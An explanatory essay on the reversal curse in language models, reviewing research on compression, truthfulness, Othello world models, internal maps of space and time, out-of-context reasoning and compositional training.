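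A shortage of space should therefore favor a shared record. Replying to the commenter who had expected an abstract association, siclabomines pointed out that the largest models have the least need to compress. This agrees with Morris and colleagues' results, in which models memorized until their capacity was full, and only then memorized less and began to generalize. However, the one-way facts in Yihua Zhu's artificial families became harder to recall as the training text outgrew the network. A good test would be to train a small model on a set of reversible facts that it has room to store once but not twice.

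### Are two-way links worth learning?

In the comments on Berglund's post, gwern suggested that one-way lookup is perhaps "a feature and not a bug", because two-way lookup is harder to build into a network and is correct for only some relations. He also thought people rarely ask about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, for her own sake. If they started to, text that names her before her son would appear in the training data, and a model could memorize it.

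This assumes that the training text looks like the top row of the table, with few reversed facts. gwern considered the opposite case, in which each reverse question is rare but there are enough of them in total for a single general solution to be worth learning. He doubted it, and said he would be surprised if fixing the reversal curse led to large gains on any benchmark that wasn't built to test for reversal.

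One of the researchers replied that it would be an interesting discovery in itself if such links took too many resources for networks to learn. gwern answered that this might not be why networks don't learn them.

Evans objected that how often people write about a fact is a poor guide to its importance. A model that helps with scientific research may need a result that is too new or too little appreciated to appear in both orders. This limits the compression argument as well as gwern's. A bit saved on a celebrity's mother shortens the description as much as a bit saved on a cure for a disease, so the argument can explain which links help compress the training text but not which ones users will need.

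gwern also claimed that a model with exactly the same internal representation of "A is B" and "B is A" would have lost information, because people use the two sentences differently. He is right about sentences. But a compressor can keep one record of who married whom and a separate record of how people talk about marriages. It would lose nothing by this, and the information about wording would apply to every couple.

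### Savings that training misses

The first time a reversed sentence about one of the 1,000 people appears, a model that could reverse the fact would need almost no bits to encode the name, while a model that could only guess would need about ten. Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test looked for this kind of saving. With 30 names in each set, reversal could have saved up to log₂ 30 bits per name, or just under five, but the test found no measurable saving.

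Training never rewarded the models for reversing those facts, but an efficient learner would prepare for text it has not yet seen. Delétang and colleagues mention prequential coding, which measures this by encoding each new piece of text before the model trains on it and adding up the bits used. By this measure, a model compresses badly if it has seen many facts in both orders and still assigns a low probability to each new reversal.

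The Simple Reversal dataset from Lampinen's group has 19,800 reversed facts in its training data. If each of its 20 relations pairs its 1,000 entities one to one, storing those reverses separately takes about 170,000 bits. A 2,000-bit mechanism would replace them all, and one 50 times as large would still take less space than they do. Yet models trained on next-token prediction did not learn to reverse the remaining facts. A lack of reversed examples probably doesn't explain this, so gwern's doubt about the mechanism's size seems justified.

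One reason models don't learn the shorter shared record is that ordinary training doesn't minimize the full description length. Next-token prediction reduces L(D | M), the number of bits needed to encode the text given the model. The number of parameters is fixed before training, and training doesn't reward leaving some of them unused. If the network has room for 170,000 more bits, it can store a second table with effectively no penalty. Weight decay is at best a rough substitute for penalizing length.

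Gradient descent probably also favors separate reverse entries, because each one lowers the loss as soon as the model learns it, whereas half a reversal mechanism may not lower it at all. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) shows more directly that training can miss short solutions. Its experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and started from weights that already solved each task exactly. Gradient descent moved the network away from the exact solution and made its performance worse under every differentiable penalty tested. Optimizing description length itself tended to preserve the solution or simplify it.

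Computing time is a further cost, and the standard theory of compression leaves it out. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the total information in two items does not depend on their order:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is the average number of bits needed to describe X, and H(Y | X) is the average number needed to describe Y once X is known. A similar rule holds for the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. If a short program computes a function, a slightly longer one computes its inverse, because it can try every possible input until one gives the right output. The same search, run over candidate names, recovers A from a model's forward probabilities. An ideal compressor with unlimited time therefore needs very few bits to reverse facts, probably fewer than the 2,000 in the example.

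But the search may need 1,000 lookups to answer one question, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with limited computing time, the order of the data can change how much of it looks random. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as cryptographers generally believe. One of their experiments used a row of cells that change according to a simple rule. A transformer learned to predict the later state from the earlier one as well as is theoretically possible, but it fell short of the theoretical limit when predicting the earlier state from the later one.

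These results show that a short solution can still be slow to run, so counting bits alone can make reversal look easier than it is for a network. They don't explain the reversal curse by themselves, because a table of 1,000 pairs is not hard to invert in the cryptographers' sense, and models trained to fill in blanks do reverse facts.

Changing the training text can favor a shared record. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* suggests that, if models gain their abilities partly by compressing text, learning to compress the same text backwards should develop some of those abilities too. Adding the reversed text also moves every fact into the bottom row of the table, where a shared record takes far less space than a second set of entries. An ideal compressor would then use the shared record. But the repaired models that Coda-Forno and colleagues examined, which were also trained in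 both directions, seem to have kept separate entries, so ordinary training does not reliably find the shared record even when it would take less space.

### Does compression favor the truth?

The same reasoning supports a hopeful claim about truthfulness. True statements all describe the same world, so a model could predict them from one record of it, but it would have to store each human mistake separately. If training favors short descriptions, the argument goes, it should favor the truth over human errors.

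Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets, the errors were random. In others, every problem of a given type contained the same systematic error, as if someone had learned a false rule. Krestnikov then measured

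share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)],

adding up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

Against random errors, the correct solution had a 59.0% share in an 86-million-parameter model. Its share was below 50% in three smaller models, perhaps partly because the smallest models tend to spread probability over solutions that never occurred in training. Against a consistent false rule, its share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and close to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Against one false rule of a different kind, its share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov does not know why.

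If training favored short descriptions, a model should prefer the truth more strongly when the false rule is longer. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the share of the correct solution was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, with no sign of an increase. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that longer falsehoods lose more.

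Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the errors were random, but 43.4% when a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the particular error used in training. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had just become less sure of the correct one.

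Half of the solutions in the training text were wrong, so even a perfect compressor would give wrong solutions exactly half of the probability overall, whether or not they follow a rule. Compression might favor a single record of the truth inside the model, but it also requires the model to predict how often people get things wrong.

The truth has an advantage when errors disagree with each other. With random errors, about a dozen wrong solutions share half of the probability, so the correct one can easily be the most probable. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out their most probable solutions, those trained on random errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule. A myth or conspiracy theory that many people repeat in the same form would not have its probability split among different versions. When 80% of the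 solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

These models are small and mathematics is unusually tidy, but results on real text are similar. Krestnikov replaced names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, always changing "France" to "Japan" and "Paris" to "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs. The models preferred the true version in slightly less than half of the pairs.

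The reversal curse removes one way in which learning a true statement could help a model predict others. Suppose a model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and is then trained on a text that falsely states that Bob's wife is Carol. If the model had a shared record of the marriage, it would assign the false sentence a very low probability, so encoding that sentence would take many more bits than encoding the true one. A model that stores the marriage only under Alice can't use it to predict the name of Bob's wife, so encoding "Carol" takes no more bits than encoding "Alice" would.

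## What other evidence is there that models join up what they learn?

Reversing a stored fact is only one way to connect pieces of knowledge. A language model that fails at it might still combine many observations into one board, map or rule. Several groups of researchers have tested whether models do this.

### Boards and street maps

The best-known test uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips all the opposing discs in a line between it and another disc of its own color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. The network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this,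 because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training games used only three of the four possible opening moves.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

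A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions when checked against the same altered boards. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

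The successful probes were nonlinear, so it was unclear how much of the board state they computed themselves rather than read from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found a linear representation of the board in the same network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with a method they describe as unsupervised.

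This is strong evidence for the structure claim, that some of a model's internal representations mirror the world. It is less informative about stored facts, because the position of the discs follows from the moves in the network's context, and models can also reverse facts in their context. The network's weights store a method for working out the board in any game.

A model can also make legal moves without having an accurate map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning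 also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to explain how this can happen. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore look at longer continuations. If s₁ and s₂ are two sequences that lead to the same state, and L(s) is the set of continuations that a model accepts after s, a coherent model must satisfy

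L(s₁) = L(s₂).

For example, if two routes end at the same corner, the model should allow the same onward journeys from both. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should also distinguish which continuations are valid after each. Reversal similarly requires the model to treat two descriptions of one thing as equivalent.

The main objection is that the taxi models' incoherence may come from their training data. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of Li's Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did badly. Experts avoid most legal moves, just as sensible drivers avoid most possible routes, so records of their games and trips leave out much of what the rules or streets allow. However, the first network also had more than 100 times as many games to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of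 variety from that of quantity.

### Coordinates inside language models

Othello networks learn one small artificial world. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether Meta's Llama-2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, represent real-world locations and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the models news headlines and the names of places, people and creative works, then trained linear probes to predict locations or dates from the models' activations.

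The table gives their results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in locations or dates that the probe accounts for, so 1 would be perfect. The error is the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true location or date than it places the item itself, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Names | R² | Error in the usual test | Error when a whole block is left out | Block |
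|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 | country |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 | state |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 | borough |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 | century |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 | decade |
| News headlines (date) | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 | year |

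Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection themselves. If a model knew only which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates from the probe's training data and put every place at its country's center. The probe would then score well, although the geometry would be in the probe and not in the model.

To check this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The error more than doubled but stayed well below what would be expected by chance. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position, which the researchers consider only weak evidence that the model has a map of its own. The results for dates are more convincing, since leaving out a century or a decade made little difference. In a smaller Llama-2 model, fixing the activation of a single neuron at different values changed the model's answer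 about which decade a famous song, film or book was written in, so the model uses at least some of this information.

A follow-up, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), finds similar information without access to a model's internal layers, using only text embeddings, the vectors that the model outputs to represent a text. This makes the finding more general, but a model doesn't necessarily use the information in its embeddings.

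A model could have an accurate internal map and still store facts in only one direction. Gurnee and Tegmark always gave the model the name of a place and used probes to read off its location, so their results don't show whether a model can get from a location to a name.

### Combining facts from separate documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer something that none of its training documents states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden cities, which were given labels such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. When asked afterwards which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning.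 When asked about a hidden city's local food, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighboring countries.

Other tasks required similar inference. In one, models trained on individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence, yet 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models gave probabilities for the bias that correctly identified the coin.

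Surprisingly, training on the documents worked better here than putting them in the prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it had up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and wasn't allowed to reason in writing. With reversal, models do better when the information is in the prompt than when they have been trained on it.

One of the tasks involved a kind of reversal. After training on inputs and outputs of simple functions such as x + 14, always with the input first, the models could work out the input from the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the model can already invert them. A model that has learned to add 14 can find the input for 30 by subtracting 14, without recalling that pair, but it can't calculate that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

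The main objection to the hidden-city result is that GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris, including roughly how far it is from other cities, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to the city. The ability was also unreliable, particularly with more complex functions, and the researchers doubted that the models of the time would show it in realistic situations.

Later work has found more examples. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models fine-tuned to always take the risky option could afterwards describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on data that agreed with some sources and contradicted others, and then absorbed more from the reliable sources than from the unreliable ones.

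Models do much worse at combining two facts when both are new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but the two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document. The training data also included 450 questions that combined two such facts, with their answers. The researchers then asked the models about 243 other pairs, for instance in which city Russ's spouse was born.

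The models could recall the individual facts, and they usually answered correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't write it out, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of answers in two of the models, and in both, the right answer was no more probable than a randomly chosen answer to another question.

The order of the network's layers does not seem to explain the failure. A transformer has to find Russ's spouse, Hay, in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace, or it will already have passed the birthplace by the time it identifies Hay. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact of each pair into earlier layers and the second into later ones, and the model still failed.

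Both steps in these questions follow the order of the training text, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing, so the reversal curse does not explain the failure. The failure suggests that models have a more general difficulty using one stored fact to reach another.

The researchers warn against generalizing from their artificial setup, because the models succeeded under other conditions. They often answered correctly if they had learned one of the facts in their original training. For example, a model might be trained on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" and then asked who created Kevin's favorite language. This success fits the hidden-city result, where the model connected a new label with what it already knew about French food. The models also succeeded when the two new facts appeared in the same document, although a document that mentions both Russ and Showing could teach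 a direct association between them.

### Learning a rule and following its consequences

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, September 2026) treats the reversal curse, the failure to combine two facts, and Vafa's incoherent maps as related problems. It tests whether models can learn a rule from examples and apply it to facts they have not seen.

The researchers built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one of these worlds, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if left leads from state 1 to state 2, right leads from state 2 to state 1. The researchers held back 5% of the transitions from training, choosing only ones that followed from the rule and the transitions in the training data. In the left-right world, about nine in ten links between states therefore appeared in both directions during training.

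The models trained on paths through these worlds in one of two ways. Under ordinary training, a model sees each state it reaches before it predicts the next. Under what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, it sees only the starting state and the actions, so it has to work out where it is along the way.

With ordinary training, the models learned every transition they were shown but did no better than chance on the missing ones. This was true for actions that undo each other, for actions that lead to the same place in either order, and for an action equivalent to two others taken in succession. Larger networks, more states and longer training made no difference in the left-right world. These results agree with the failure on Lampinen's Simple Reversal dataset but not with Wang and Sun's success with nameless entities.

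Compositional training on the same paths raised average accuracy on these three kinds of rule to 96%. It did not help with a cyclical rule, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

The researchers then tried a similar change of wording on language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They took relations among 512 people from Wikidata and gave the people new names. One version of the text named everyone along a path, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts, and the models always learned by next-token prediction.

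| Missing fact | Everyone named | Middle person left out |
|---|---|---|
| predecessor, given the successor relation (or the opposite) | about 1% | 45% |
| grandparent, given the parents | about 1% | 73% |
| child, given the parent relation (or the opposite) | failed | failed |

The 1% is an average over the first two rows. The grandparent score is probably too high, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" comes close to stating the answer. When the researchers removed such shortcuts from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, which is still far above chance.

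The failure with parents and children is the most relevant to Tom Cruise and his mother. Detkov and Thomson suspected that it arises because a parent can have several children, and tested this with artificial family trees. With compositional training, accuracy was 99% when every parent had one child. It fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of having a second child, and to 3% or less when the chance was 75% or higher. Parents in the Wikidata set have 2.5 children on average.

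Even where compositional training worked, the models didn't follow a rule's consequences very far. In worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter, the researchers counted how many rounds of inference each missing transition required. A model trained on two-step paths recovered 95% of one-round transitions, 49% of two-round transitions, 15% of three-round transitions and 5% of four-round transitions. Training on four-step paths raised the two-round score to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest inferences was only around 20%. A globally coherent model, one that respects all the equivalences in its domain, wouldn't have this limit.

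These experiments used small networks and language models of medium size at most, so they don't show what the largest commercial models can do. They are still good evidence that the training method affects whether a model connects what it learns, since the two methods used the same paths.

### Is it a matter of how many observations there are?

Judging by these successes and failures, models seem to combine information when many observations depend on the same hidden structure, and to fail with isolated facts such as who is whose mother. The table lists the clearest cases, including the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues.

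| What the model has to work out | Training data that bear on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the board in Othello | 20 million games | 0.01% illegal moves |
| the identity of a hidden city | 5,045 distances and directions | right 56% of the time |
| the streets of Manhattan | a large set of taxi routes | incoherent map |
| that left and right undo each other | about 920 links in both directions | chance, with ordinary training |
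| the birthplace of Russ's spouse | two facts, each in 30 wordings | chance |
| an invented celebrity's name from a description | one fact in 30 wordings | no better than a random name |

The pattern fits the first two rows and the last two, but not the middle ones, which show that many observations of one structure aren't enough for a model to recover it. Thousands of taxi routes depend on one street map, and hundreds of links follow the rule about left and right, yet the models didn't properly recover either the map or the rule.

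The difficulty of the inference doesn't explain the results either. Three exact distances normally fix a point on the globe, but finding it takes some geometry, and the model then has to recognize the city there. To name an invented director from the title of her film, the model needs only the one sentence that links them.

A better explanation is that models infer a hidden structure when doing so helps them predict their training text. An Othello network needs to represent the board to predict the legal moves, and identifying City 50337 as Paris improves thousands of predictions about distances. In the left-right world, a network under ordinary training can store each transition separately and predict the training data perfectly without learning the rule. Lampinen's group argued that the reverse of an isolated fact isn't useful during training either.

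This explanation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, including the size of the model and whether the answer was in its context. None of these studies tests the explanation directly. The closest test is another experiment by Detkov and Thomson, in which one action always had the same effect as two others in succession. They kept the world the same size and varied the number of transitions that showed this rule.

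| Transitions showing the rule | 31 | 62 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on missing transitions | 2% | 4% | 11% | 24% | 62% | 93% |

So more evidence for a rule makes a model better at applying it, at least with compositional training. With ordinary training, the models failed no matter how much evidence they had. But the experiment varied only the amount of evidence for the general rule, not the number of observations that depended on any particular missing fact.

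Researchers could test this more directly by repeating the hidden-city experiment with 3, 30 or 3,000 different distances for each city, using paraphrases to keep the amount of text the same. After giving the models some practice at producing the labels, they could also ask which numbered city is Paris. If the models could name the city from its label but not the label from the city, then even a fact they had inferred from thousands of distances would be stored in only one direction.
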